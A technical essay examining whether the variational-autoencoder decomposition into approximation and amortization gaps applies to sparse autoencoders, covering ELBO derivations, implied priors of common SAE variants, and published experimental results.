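# Does the inference-gap theory of variational autoencoders apply to sparse autoencoders?

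## The two kinds of autoencoder and the theory in question

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns an input into a vector of numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training adjusts both halves until the reconstruction is close to the input.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a probability model that people train on images or text to generate new samples or to get a compact description of each item. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for studying other neural networks. Its inputs are activation vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between the layers of a network such as a language model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a set that can contain millions, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise.

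Both kinds use a single encoder for all inputs. This is fast because encoding a new input takes one pass through a network and no search, but a single function seldom gives every input its best code. VAE researchers have an exact account of the resulting loss, with a name for each part, and papers on SAEs now describe encoder error in the same terms. The VAE account depends on quantities that an SAE may not have, so it needs a full explanation first.

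### The VAE as a probability model

A VAE assumes that a random process generates the data. In the version that *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced, this process first draws a code z from a distribution p(z), called the prior. It then draws the observation x from a distribution p(x|z), called the likelihood, which depends on the code. The paper's standard prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance in every coordinate, so it has no parameters to learn. The decoder, a neural network, supplies the likelihood. It takes a code and outputs the parameters of a distribution over inputs. For real-valued data this distribution is a Gaussian, and for black-and-white images the parameters are each pixel's probability of being on.

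Two more quantities follow by the rules of probability. Averaging the likelihood over all codes gives the probability of the input under the model,

$$p(x)=\int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

and its logarithm, log p(x), is the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, p(z|x) = p(x|z)p(z)/p(x), which assigns to every code its probability of having produced this x. The posterior is usually spread out, because several codes can account for the same input.

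A neural network decoder makes the integral, and therefore the posterior, impossible to compute exactly. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) points out that the joint probability p(x,z) is easy to compute, so knowing either the evidence or the posterior would give the other by division.

The encoder is a second network that approximates the posterior over z. It reads x and outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of z, which define a distribution q(z|x). This distribution is usually a factorized Gaussian, which treats the coordinates as independent given x. Older variational methods ran a separate optimization for each datapoint to find its mean and variance. A VAE instead uses one network whose weights are shared across all datapoints, an approach called amortization. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders,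 and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the network's output for input i approximates the pair of parameters that an optimizer would have found for that input alone.

### The evidence lower bound

One identity ties the encoder's error to the evidence, and its proof is short. Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over codes from q(z|x) changes nothing. Bayes' rule allows p(x,z)/p(z|x) to take the place of p(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) inside the logarithm, and splitting the result, gives

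$$\log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z|x)}\right].$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the posterior, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. The first average can therefore never exceed log p(x), hence its name, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). In short:

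$$\log p(x)=\mathrm{ELBO}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

There is no approximation in this. Whatever the ELBO lacks of the evidence is exactly the encoder's divergence from the true posterior.

The ELBO has the further merit that one can estimate it without knowing the evidence or the posterior. An equivalent form is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

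The first term is high when the decoder, given codes from q, assigns x a high probability. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, it is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to scale and a constant. The second term grows in size as q moves away from the prior. An ordinary autoencoder also has a reconstruction term plus a regularizer, a connection Kingma and Welling drew in their 2013 paper.

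In a toy example, z is either 0 or 1, each with prior probability one half, and the decoder gives x probability 0.2 when z = 0 and 0.6 when z = 1. Then p(x) = 0.4, the evidence ln p(x) is −0.916, and the posterior probability of z = 1 is 0.75. An encoder that gives each value of z probability one half reaches an ELBO of −1.060. This is 0.144 below the evidence, which equals the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the posterior. These quantities are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

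### Splitting the gap in two

That shortfall can have two causes. The posterior may have a shape that no factorized Gaussian can match, or a well-fitting Gaussian may exist and the encoder may fail to output it. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the two. Write L[q] for the ELBO at the encoder's output, Q for the family of distributions the encoder may choose from, and q\* for the member of Q with the highest ELBO for the input at hand. Then

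$$\underbrace{\log p(x)-L[q]}_{\text{inference gap}}=\underbrace{\log p(x)-L[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{L[q^*]-L[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The identity above turns each difference of bounds into KL divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z|x))=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p(z|x))}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z|x))-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p(z|x))}_{\text{amortization}}.$$

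In the toy case, suppose that Q contains only distributions that give each value of z a probability of at most 0.6. The best of these gives z = 1 a probability of 0.6, and its bound is 0.054 nats below the log evidence. This difference is the approximation gap. The encoder gives both values equal probability, which lowers the bound by another 0.090 nats, the amortization gap.

The two gaps have different remedies. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) lists richer families of distributions for the approximation gap, and methods that refine the encoder's output separately for each input for the amortization gap.

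Measuring the gaps requires three numbers per input. L[q] is easy to estimate by running the encoder and averaging the ELBO over samples, 5,000 of them in this study. For L[q\*], Cremer and colleagues optimized a mean and a variance for each image by gradient steps, without the encoder, starting from the prior and stopping when the average ELBO no longer improved.

The evidence is the quantity that is hard to compute, so they used the higher of two lower bounds on it. One is the importance-weighted bound from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015). Computing it means drawing k codes from the encoder's distribution, averaging the ratio p(x,z)/q(z|x) over them, and taking the logarithm of the average. With k = 1 this is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues proved that the bound never loosens as k grows, and that it converges to log p(x) if the ratio is bounded.

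The other bound comes from annealed importance sampling, which moves samples from the prior to the posterior through a long series of intermediate distributions p(z)p(x|z)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1. Each sample accumulates an importance weight along the way. Cremer and colleagues ran 100 chains of 10,000 steps each. Because the chains start at the prior, a bad encoder does not affect the estimate.

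A lower bound alone doesn't show how far it is below the true value. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) had used a way to check this in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*. When the model itself generates a datapoint, the code that produced it is known and is an exact sample from the posterior. Running the annealing backwards from that sample gives an upper bound on log p(x), so the true value lies between the two bounds. In the 2018 study, the bounds were within 0.1 nat of each other for the two simpler datasets and within 1 nat for the hardest. The check applies to real images only to the extent that the simulated ones resemble them.

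The remaining errors have known directions. If the evidence estimate is too low, the true approximation gap is larger than the reported one, but the amortization gap is unaffected because it does not contain log p(x). If the per-image optimization stopped early, the reported approximation gap includes some of the amortization gap.

### What the measurements showed

Cremer and colleagues trained small VAEs on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and a version of the CIFAR-10 colour photographs that keeps one bit per colour channel. The figures below are for factorized Gaussian encoders, in nats, averaged over 1,000 training images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10.

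| Dataset | Evidence (estimate) | ELBO at best factorized Gaussian | ELBO at encoder's output | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −89.80 | −91.23 | −92.57 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −97.47 | −100.53 | −104.75 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | −816.9 | −831.65 | −869.12 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap makes up just under half of the total inference gap on MNIST and about 72 per cent on CIFAR. Cremer and colleagues concluded from this that better inference would come mainly from better encoders. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026), citing earlier work, still repeats that the amortization gap is often larger than the approximation gap. The numbers are solid for the models tested, but they are weak evidence for a general law because they cover only three datasets and networks with a few hundred units per layer, and the two gaps were about equal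 on one of the datasets. They also come from training images. On held-out images the amortization gap grew while the approximation gap hardly changed, so the encoder had overfitted.

When the encoder had 500 hidden units per layer instead of 200, the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST fell from 4.22 to 3.09, while the approximation gap rose from 3.06 to 3.65. The approximation gap could rise because the decoder was also new, and a new decoder has a new posterior. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the encoder.

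A different experiment did hold the decoder fixed. Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, discarded its encoder and fitted new ones that mapped pixels linearly to means and variances, with no hidden layers. With a factorized Gaussian, the approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap was 43.22. When they passed the linear encoder's Gaussian through a flow, a chain of invertible transformations that can change its shape, the gaps fell to 0.43 and 12.86. Most of the benefit of the richer family was a smaller amortization gap, because the flow's extra parameters also helped map each image to its distribution. A single design change can therefore affect both gaps, even though they are defined separately.

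Although a factorized Gaussian is a crude shape, the table shows that the best one comes within 1.5 nats of log p(x) on MNIST, because training also changes the decoder, which determines the posterior. Since the ELBO equals log p(x) minus a KL divergence, training can raise it by making the data more probable or by making the posterior easier to approximate, a trade-off that Burda and colleagues had already described. To measure the effect, Cremer and colleagues compared two MNIST models, one trained with factorized Gaussians and one with a more flexible family. The best factorized Gaussian fell 1.43 nats short of log p(x) in the first and 24.60 nats short in the second, because the decoder had adapted to the family of q used in training. Decoders with more capacity adapted better, with the approximation gap falling from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four.

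A small approximation gap therefore shows only that training has fitted the decoder and the family of distributions to each other. It is not evidence that the codes behind real images resemble independent Gaussians.

The 2018 definition of the amortization gap covers every reason the encoder misses q\*, whether the network is too small or its training stopped too soon. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) refines this definition by splitting the gap in two. The amortization gap becomes the loss that remains at the best setting of the encoder's weights, and a separate optimization gap covers the distance between that setting and the weights that training found. The distinction will matter for SAEs, because an encoder can fail to find good codes either because no setting of its weights would find them or because training did not reach a setting that would.

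Other work tries to reduce the gap directly. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that adjusts the shared encoder for each input, and reports a smaller amortization gap on synthetic data with a known true posterior.

### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

SAEs descend from a different tradition. Sparse coding represents an input vector x as a combination of a few columns, or atoms, of a matrix D, the dictionary. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, which means that it has more atoms than x has dimensions, so many different codes would reproduce x equally well and sparsity has to decide among them. The classical method finds the code for each input by solving

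$$\min_z\;\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in z, which drives many of them to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. Dictionary learning alternates between solving this problem with D fixed and updating D with the codes fixed. The atoms must keep unit length, because otherwise scaling up the atoms and scaling down the codes would shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction. There is no encoder, so each new input requires a new optimization.

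An SAE keeps the dictionary and learns an encoder. In the notation of O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b_d .$$

The encoder is one linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function σ, and the decoder is linear. Researchers use SAEs on language models because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. If so, an SAE with many more latents than the activation has dimensions might separate the features. O'Neill and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on activations of GPT-4.

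Every common SAE minimizes squared reconstruction error. They differ in how they get the zeros:

- The L1 version uses for σ the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers by zero, and adds the L1 penalty from sparse coding to the training loss. The penalty also shrinks the values that stay active.
- TopK keeps the k largest outputs of the linear map for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, and k fixes the sparsity in advance. Whether a latent survives now depends on its competitors as well as on its own value.
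- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs at once. It keeps k values per input on average, so one input can use more latents and another fewer. After training, a fixed threshold usually takes over from the comparison within the batch.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes the others. Training usually penalizes the number of active latents. That count has no useful gradient, so the training procedure substitutes an approximate one.

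All four encoders are about as shallow as the linear one that lost 43 nats on MNIST, but that result does not by itself imply a large amortization gap here, because nats measure log-probability and none of these four losses is, on its face, a log-probability. An SAE outputs one code for each input and one reconstruction for each code. Its designers specify no prior, no distribution over codes and no noise around the reconstruction.

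Wu and colleagues faced part of this problem with generative adversarial networks, whose decoders are also deterministic. Such a decoder puts all the probability for a given code on a single point, so the density at a real input can be infinite or exactly zero. To measure this density, Wu and colleagues had to assume Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. An SAE would need a similar assumption and also a prior.

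Work on SAEs has nonetheless adopted the VAE vocabulary, sometimes with a caveat. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adapts amortized inference to sparse coding but notes that the encoder then infers a sparse vector of coefficients rather than a posterior distribution. A VAE's encoder is measured against the best q in its family, and ultimately against the true posterior and the evidence, p(x). The SAE loss contains no p(x), so the error of an SAE's encoder has to be defined against some other standard.

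## What plays the part of the prior and the posterior

An SAE has a posterior only if we add a probability model. The usual model assumes that each activation is its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise and that the codes come from a sparse prior. The SAE loss then equals the negative log posterior density, up to scale and a constant, so the code with the lowest loss is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single code with the highest posterior density.

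### From the loss to a posterior mode

Suppose that an activation is x = Dz + ε, where the noise ε is Gaussian with variance s² in each of d coordinates. The likelihood is

$$p(x|z)=(2\pi s^2)^{-d/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-Dz\|_2^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Suppose also that each of the M latents independently follows a Laplace distribution of scale b, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails on both sides:

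$$p(z)=\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z_j|/b}=(2b)^{-M}e^{-\|z\|_1/b}.$$

By Bayes' rule the posterior is the product of these two, divided by p(x), which does not depend on z. Its negative logarithm is therefore

$$-\log p(z|x)=\frac{1}{2s^2}\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\frac{1}{b}\|z\|_1+\text{constant}.$$

Multiplying by 2s² does not move the minimum, and it gives the sparse-coding objective,

$$\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2s^2}{b}.$$

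A heavy penalty thus corresponds to noisy data or to a prior that expects small codes.

This argument is older than SAEs. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model SAEs and credits it to Olshausen and Field, who published *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* in 1996 and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* in 1997.

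The derivation makes the best code the mode of a posterior, but the loss does not determine how wide that posterior is, because λ fixes only the ratio of s² to b. Suppose there is a single latent with D = 1 and the input is x = 3. If s² and b are both 1, then λ = 2, the mode is z = 2, and the posterior has a standard deviation of about 1. If s² and b are both 0.01, λ and the mode are unchanged, but the standard deviation is 0.1. An SAE trained with λ = 2 is compatible with either posterior, and it has no counterpart to the variance that a VAE's encoder outputs.

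The derivation also holds the dictionary D fixed, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, by Mencattini and colleagues, states in its step-by-step proof. SAE training changes D as well, seeking the dictionary that does best with one code per input. Maximum likelihood would instead average over all codes, so the SAE loss does not become a bound on the evidence. Lubana and colleagues also leave the encoder out of the derivation by setting aside the requirement that the code be an encoder output. The mode is therefore the code that a separate optimization for each input would find, which a trained encoder only approximates.

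### The priors of the common SAEs

The same steps can be reversed for any penalty by changing its sign, exponentiating it, and treating the result as a prior. Lubana and colleagues did this for the four common SAEs. The result is a proper density, meaning it integrates to 1, in some cases but not others.

| SAE | Prior over one code, according to Lubana and colleagues | Is it a proper density? |
|---|---|---|
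| ReLU with L1 penalty | Every latent follows the same Laplace distribution, independently | Yes; for codes that cannot be negative it becomes an exponential distribution |
| TopK | All sets of k active latents are equally likely; active values are uniform between 0 and a cap | A proper distribution if the cap is finite, but with no ordinary density over all M latents |
| JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents | The number of active latents is random; given that number, all sets are equally likely; active values are uniform up to a cap | Not as written; proper with a finite cap and a point mass at zero |
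| BatchTopK | As for JumpReLU, with the average number of active latents fixed at k | As for JumpReLU |

JumpReLU's penalty suggests a prior proportional to exp(−η‖z‖₀), where ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries and η sets the strength. As an ordinary density, this expression integrates to infinity and does not favor sparse codes. Codes with at least one entry at exactly zero occupy no volume in M-dimensional space, just as a line occupies no area. All other codes have M nonzero entries, so the expression has the same value, exp(−ηM), for each of them.

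The repair is to give each latent some probability of being exactly zero and to spread the rest uniformly up to a cap c. With the natural weighting, the odds that a latent is active are then c·exp(−η), and the number of active latents follows a binomial distribution. The prior's sparsity therefore depends on the cap as well as the penalty, even though the cap does not appear in the loss. With 10,000 latents and odds of 0.01, about 99 are active on average, and doubling the cap raises that average to about 196.

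The TopK loss doesn't penalize the size of active values, so the corresponding prior over those values is uniform. Unlike a Laplace prior, it doesn't shrink them, so the posterior mode for a given active set is the ordinary least-squares fit within the cap.

BatchTopK fits the scheme less well. Lubana and colleagues write its prior as exp(−λ|‖z‖₀ − k|), which would penalize each input for using more or fewer than k latents. But training constrains only the average number of latents per input across the batch. Enforcing that constraint with a multiplier gives the JumpReLU form, with η adjusted to meet the target. Fixing the batch total also makes the inputs dependent on each other, since an input that uses more latents leaves fewer for the others, though this effect is small in a large batch.

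### A topic model with the same loss

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives the L1 loss differently, starting from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard model of text in which each document mixes several topics and each word comes from one of them. The paper's version models an activation as a sum of many small contributions instead of a document as a bag of words. The number of contributions follows a Poisson distribution with mean ρ. Each contribution belongs to topic j with probability θⱼ and is a vector along that topic's direction, with a length drawn from a gamma distribution. The topic directions are the dictionary atoms, and the total lengths along them form the code.

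The total for one topic is a compound Poisson-gamma variable, a gamma-distributed amount added up a Poisson number of times. Girrbach and Akata let ρ go to infinity while the contributions shrink, so that the totals stay finite. In that limit each total follows a gamma distribution. They then write the code as z = rθ, where r is the total strength and θ holds the topic proportions. An exponential prior on r and a uniform prior on θ give the negative log posterior

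$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\beta\|z\|_1+\text{constant},\qquad z\ge 0,$$

where β is the rate of the exponential. This is the L1 loss again.

This prior differs from the earlier one, however. The expression above is a density over the pair (r, θ), and the position of a mode depends on the variables used. Converting the expression into a density over z divides it by ‖z‖₁ to the power M − 1, which makes it infinite at z = 0, so the posterior mode over z would be the all-zero code for every input. The average total strength is 1/β under this prior, but would be M/β under independent exponential priors on the latents. With 16,000 latents, the average therefore differs by a factor of 16,000 between two models that share the same loss.

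The derivation also has a weak step. To replace the realized topic shares with θ, Girrbach and Akata need the gamma distribution of r to have a large shape parameter, but to get the L1 loss they set that parameter to 1. Taking the limit of large ρ also removes exact zeros from the prior. The original model produces them because, with finitely many contributions, topic j receives none with probability exp(−ρθⱼ), but this probability goes to zero as ρ grows.

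Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE latents are themes that combine to explain an activation, and that we should not expect each one to be useful for steering a model. That may be right, but we cannot establish it from the loss, since a model with independent latents and no topics leads to the same loss.

### Independence across tokens and patches

So far the prior has concerned the code of a single activation. Training adds up the penalty over many activations, and exponentiating a sum gives a product:

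$$p(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big),$$

where R is the penalty and t runs over the tokens of a text, the word pieces that a language model processes. Under this prior the codes at different tokens are independent and identically distributed. Lubana and colleagues point out a consequence for sparsity: the number of active latents has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. A VAE trained on unrelated images also treats its inputs as independent, and there the assumption does little harm. The tokens of one text are related.

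Lubana and colleagues tested the assumption on the activations of two pretrained language models. They estimated how many directions the activations occupy at each position by taking the inverse of the average squared cosine similarity between activations at that position in different texts. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They also projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, the projection accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance.

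These measurements show that activations depend on context, but they do not by themselves show that the independence prior makes the codes worse. An SAE computes each code from its activation, so related activations will produce related codes. The prior matters where several codes reconstruct the activation about equally well, because nothing in the loss favours the one that agrees with the neighbouring tokens.

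Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE can break up local structure. If activations near some point vary in more directions than the SAE has active latents, no fixed set of latents can reconstruct them all, so an SAE with low error must switch to different latents for nearby inputs. The proof uses only the limit on active latents, so it would hold whatever dependence between tokens the prior included. Their remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, does target this dependence by using an attention layer to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens. It assumes independence over time only for the remainder.

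### Replacing the independence prior

The same product form appears in SAEs trained on vision models, where the index runs over the square patches of an image. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* notes that shuffling the patches together with their codes does not change the loss. The objective therefore does not favour a latent that covers a whole object over one that fires on scattered pieces of it.

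Mencattini and colleagues replaced the prior and derived a new loss from it. Their model writes the code of patch i as uᵢ + vᵢ, where the smooth part uᵢ tends to agree with the neighbouring patches and the innovation vᵢ tends to differ from them. The negative log prior contains an L1 penalty on each part and, for each pair of neighbours, a term proportional to

$$\|u_i-u_j\|_2^2-\|v_i-v_j\|_2^2 .$$

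A further penalty on the size of v keeps the negative term from going to minus infinity. With Gaussian noise, the posterior mode minimizes reconstruction error plus these penalties. Spatial-SAE is an SAE trained on this loss. For real images, its encoder uses attention to estimate the smooth part of a patch from the neighbouring patches alone, then encodes what the smooth part does not reconstruct.

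The first experiments used synthetic images with known concepts. Each image was a 16 × 16 grid of patches whose activations mixed smooth regions with small local spots, generated by a procedure that differed from the model's own prior. Across 60 settings of the generator and five random seeds, Mencattini and colleagues made 300 matched comparisons for each of the four SAE types. Spatial-SAE had a higher F1 score for identifying which concepts are active in every comparison with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85 per cent of those with ReLU. The average win rate over the four types is 96 per cent, which matches their headline result of better concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings. Spatial-SAE reconstructed worse than TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU in every comparison, but always better than JumpReLU.

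The comparison behind that figure favours the spatial model, which received the true smooth and innovation signals as separate inputs in these synthetic tests, while the standard SAE received only their sum. Mencattini and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with TopK in 159 configurations, giving two models the same separated inputs and adding the spatial penalty to only one. The penalty raised F1 in 91 per cent of configurations at its weakest setting and in 79 per cent at its strongest. Even without the penalty, the model with separated inputs beat the standard SAE in 98 per cent of configurations. The prior helps, but much of the spatial model's advantage in the 288 settings could come from the extra information in its inputs.

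The model gets no such help on real images. Mencattini and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer, for images from the ADE20K dataset, in which people have labelled every pixel. The table shows results, as percentages, at an average of 16 active latents per patch. The concept score is the F1 of the latent that best matches each labelled class, divided by the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the same activations.

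| SAE | Variance explained: standard | Variance explained: Spatial-SAE | Concept score: standard | Concept score: Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.4 | 52.4 | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| BatchTopK | 69.2 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| ReLU | 53.7 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| JumpReLU | 52.2 | 41.4 | 52.1 | 56.7 |

The concept score rose by 4 to 8 points, more than the spread between seeds, and the variance explained fell by 11 to 18 points. The loss is concentrated in fine spatial detail. Mencattini and colleagues call it modest and accept it because they think latents that mix unrelated concepts can improve reconstruction. But an 18-point loss is large for someone who wants the SAE to account for everything in the activation.

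The new encoder could explain part of these changes, since it reads neighbouring patches and a standard encoder does not. An ablation with TopK removed that difference by using an encoder that sees only the patch itself. In that setup, adding the spatial penalty raised the concept score in all 14 matched comparisons, by a median of 6.5 points, and lowered explained variance by 5.5 points. At a hundred times the chosen penalty strength, however, the median score was 43 points lower than at a setting ten times weaker. The theorem is derived only for the L1 version of the model. It does not cover TopK, which gained most, because TopK gets its sparsity from the encoder.

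### Other readings of the same penalty

The MAP reading takes the penalty to be the negative logarithm of the prior. Gribonval challenged this step in 2011 in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as maximum a posteriori estimation?* MAP estimation uses the mode of the posterior, but one can instead use its mean, the average of all codes weighted by their posterior probability. *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) restates the earlier result that, with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior also minimizes a squared error plus a penalty. Interpreting that penalty as the negative logarithm of the prior generally gives the wrong prior.

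An example from Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, shows how wrong it can be. A signal is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and one observes it with Gaussian noise of variance 2. The posterior mean given an observation y is tanh(y/2). The same function minimizes (z − y)²/4 plus the penalty

$$R(z)=\tfrac12\big[(1+z)\log(1+z)+(1-z)\log(1-z)\big]-\tfrac14 z^2,\qquad |z|\le 1 .$$

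This penalty is smallest at z = 0. If it were a negative log prior, 0 would be the most probable value and −1 and 1 the least probable. But under the true prior, the signal is always −1 or 1.

An SAE, unlike this example, has a dictionary between the code and the data, but the result still holds. Liu cites Gribonval and Machart's extension to observations that are a linear function of the unknown plus noise. *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression* (2022) proves a related theorem for approximate posteriors. For each candidate vector of coefficients, it takes the highest ELBO among distributions in the allowed family with that mean. The negative of this value is again a squared error plus a penalty. A penalized loss can therefore come from a variational posterior whose mean, rather than mode, is the estimate.

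This objection, in its strict form, does not apply to the L1 penalty. With one latent, the L1 solution is exactly zero over an interval of inputs. A posterior mean cannot be constant over an interval, because its slope equals the posterior variance divided by the noise variance (a formula Liu uses), which is positive unless the prior is a single point. *Bayesian l0-regularized Least Squares* (2017) describes the regularized solution as a posterior mean under an implied prior. That description therefore cannot extend to penalties that produce exact zeros. For L1 SAEs, the ambiguity about the prior comes from the choice of variables, as in the topic model, and from the unknown noise level.

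Liu's main theorem shows a further difference between the two readings. Under the MAP reading, the same penalty works at every noise level, with only its weight changing, but for posterior means no single penalty works at two noise levels if the prior has bounded support and is not concentrated at a single point. The difference can be small in practice. In the example above, using the penalty matched to variance 2 at variance 3 adds only about 0.0026 to the mean squared error.

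A second objection is that a draw from a Laplace prior has no entries that are exactly zero. It is not close to sparse either, since on average the largest 1 per cent of its entries carry only about 16 per cent of the total squared size. *Compressible distributions for high-dimensional statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2012) examines which priors produce nearly sparse vectors. Mencattini and colleagues concede that their own prior's samples are not sparse, although its modes can be. Under a Laplace prior, every latent is also nonzero with posterior probability 1 for every input, so the posterior cannot represent uncertainty about whether a latent is active. Representing that uncertainty requires a prior with a point mass at zero, which some SAEs with sampled codes have.

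The codes of a trained SAE therefore need not look like draws from the implied prior, even when the model is exactly right. In the one-latent example with s² and b both equal to 1, suppose the model itself generates the data. The posterior mode is zero whenever the input lies between −1 and 1, which happens for 48 per cent of inputs, although the true code is never zero. So a histogram of SAE codes that doesn't match a Laplace curve does not refute the prior. In a real SAE, the codes can also differ from the prior because the encoder's output differs from the posterior mode and the dictionary has adapted to the encoder.

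A better test is to draw codes from the prior, decode them, add noise, and compare the results with real activations. The Laplace prior does badly on this test even in theory. Under this prior, an activation would be a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it would be close to Gaussian unless a few atoms dominated. A Gaussian distribution does not single out the directions that SAEs are meant to find.

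Defenders of the prior reading can reply that it is useful even if nobody believes the prior, because it makes the SAE loss's assumptions explicit. The penalty appears only to encourage sparsity, but reading it as a prior shows that it also assumes that tokens are independent, that sparsity does not change along a text and that every set of active latents is equally likely. Lubana and colleagues checked the first two assumptions against activations and found them false. Mencattini and colleagues relaxed the corresponding assumption for images and got latents that match labelled objects better.

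This reply is correct but limited. The gains in the experiments support the assumption that neighbouring patches tend to share concepts, but they do not confirm that SAE codes are posterior modes. A researcher could have added a smoothness penalty between neighbouring patches without any probability model, and sparse coding with graph penalties existed before Spatial-SAE.

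## What happens to the evidence bound

SAE training fits both the codes and the dictionary, but the MAP interpretation does not justify fitting the dictionary. In a VAE, the ELBO justifies fitting the decoder because it is a lower bound on log p(x). The SAE loss does not generally provide such a bound, because it evaluates the joint density p(x,z) at a single code and omits the ELBO's entropy term.

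### A point mass on a continuous code

Another form of the ELBO is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,z)]+H(q),$$

where H(q), the entropy, measures how spread out q is. An SAE outputs one code, which corresponds to a q with all its probability at one point. A Gaussian with standard deviation τ in each of M coordinates has entropy (M/2) log(2πeτ²), and this goes to minus infinity as τ goes to zero. The ELBO of a point mass is therefore minus infinity for every input and every dictionary. *Approximate inference*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, calls the bound "infinitely loose" in this case and adds that noise around the code would make it meaningful again.

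An example with one latent shows how much the ELBO falls as q narrows. Let z follow a standard Gaussian and let x equal Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, with D = 1 and an observed input of x = 1. Then x has variance 1.01 under the model, and log p(x) = −1.419. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0.990 and standard deviation 0.0995, and the ELBO equals log p(x) when q matches it. If q keeps this mean but has a standard deviation of 0.01, the ELBO falls to −3.22, and at 0.001 it is −5.52. Each further tenfold narrowing lowers the ELBO by 2.30 nats. With 16,000 such latents, narrowing q tenfold in all of them would lower it by about 36,800 nats.

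Nobody can train on an objective that is always minus infinity, so MAP methods drop H(q). In the example, this leaves log p(x,z\*) = −0.030, where z\* is the posterior mode. This value is 1.39 nats above log p(x), so it is not a lower bound. The excess equals log p(z\*|x), which is positive because the posterior density peaks at about 4 (a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1). The excess also depends on the units of the code. Measuring z in units ten times larger multiplies the joint density by ten and raises its logarithm by 2.30 nats, to 2.27, without changing the model or its evidence. The entropy term would have fallen by the same amount and cancelled the increase.

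None of this happens with discrete codes. p(x) is then the sum of the probabilities p(x,z) over the possible codes, so no single term can exceed the total, and a point mass has entropy zero. In the first toy example, where z was 0 or 1, putting all of q on z = 1 gives an ELBO of ln 0.3 = −1.204. This is 0.288 (−ln 0.75) below the log evidence of −0.916, because q ignores the other code.

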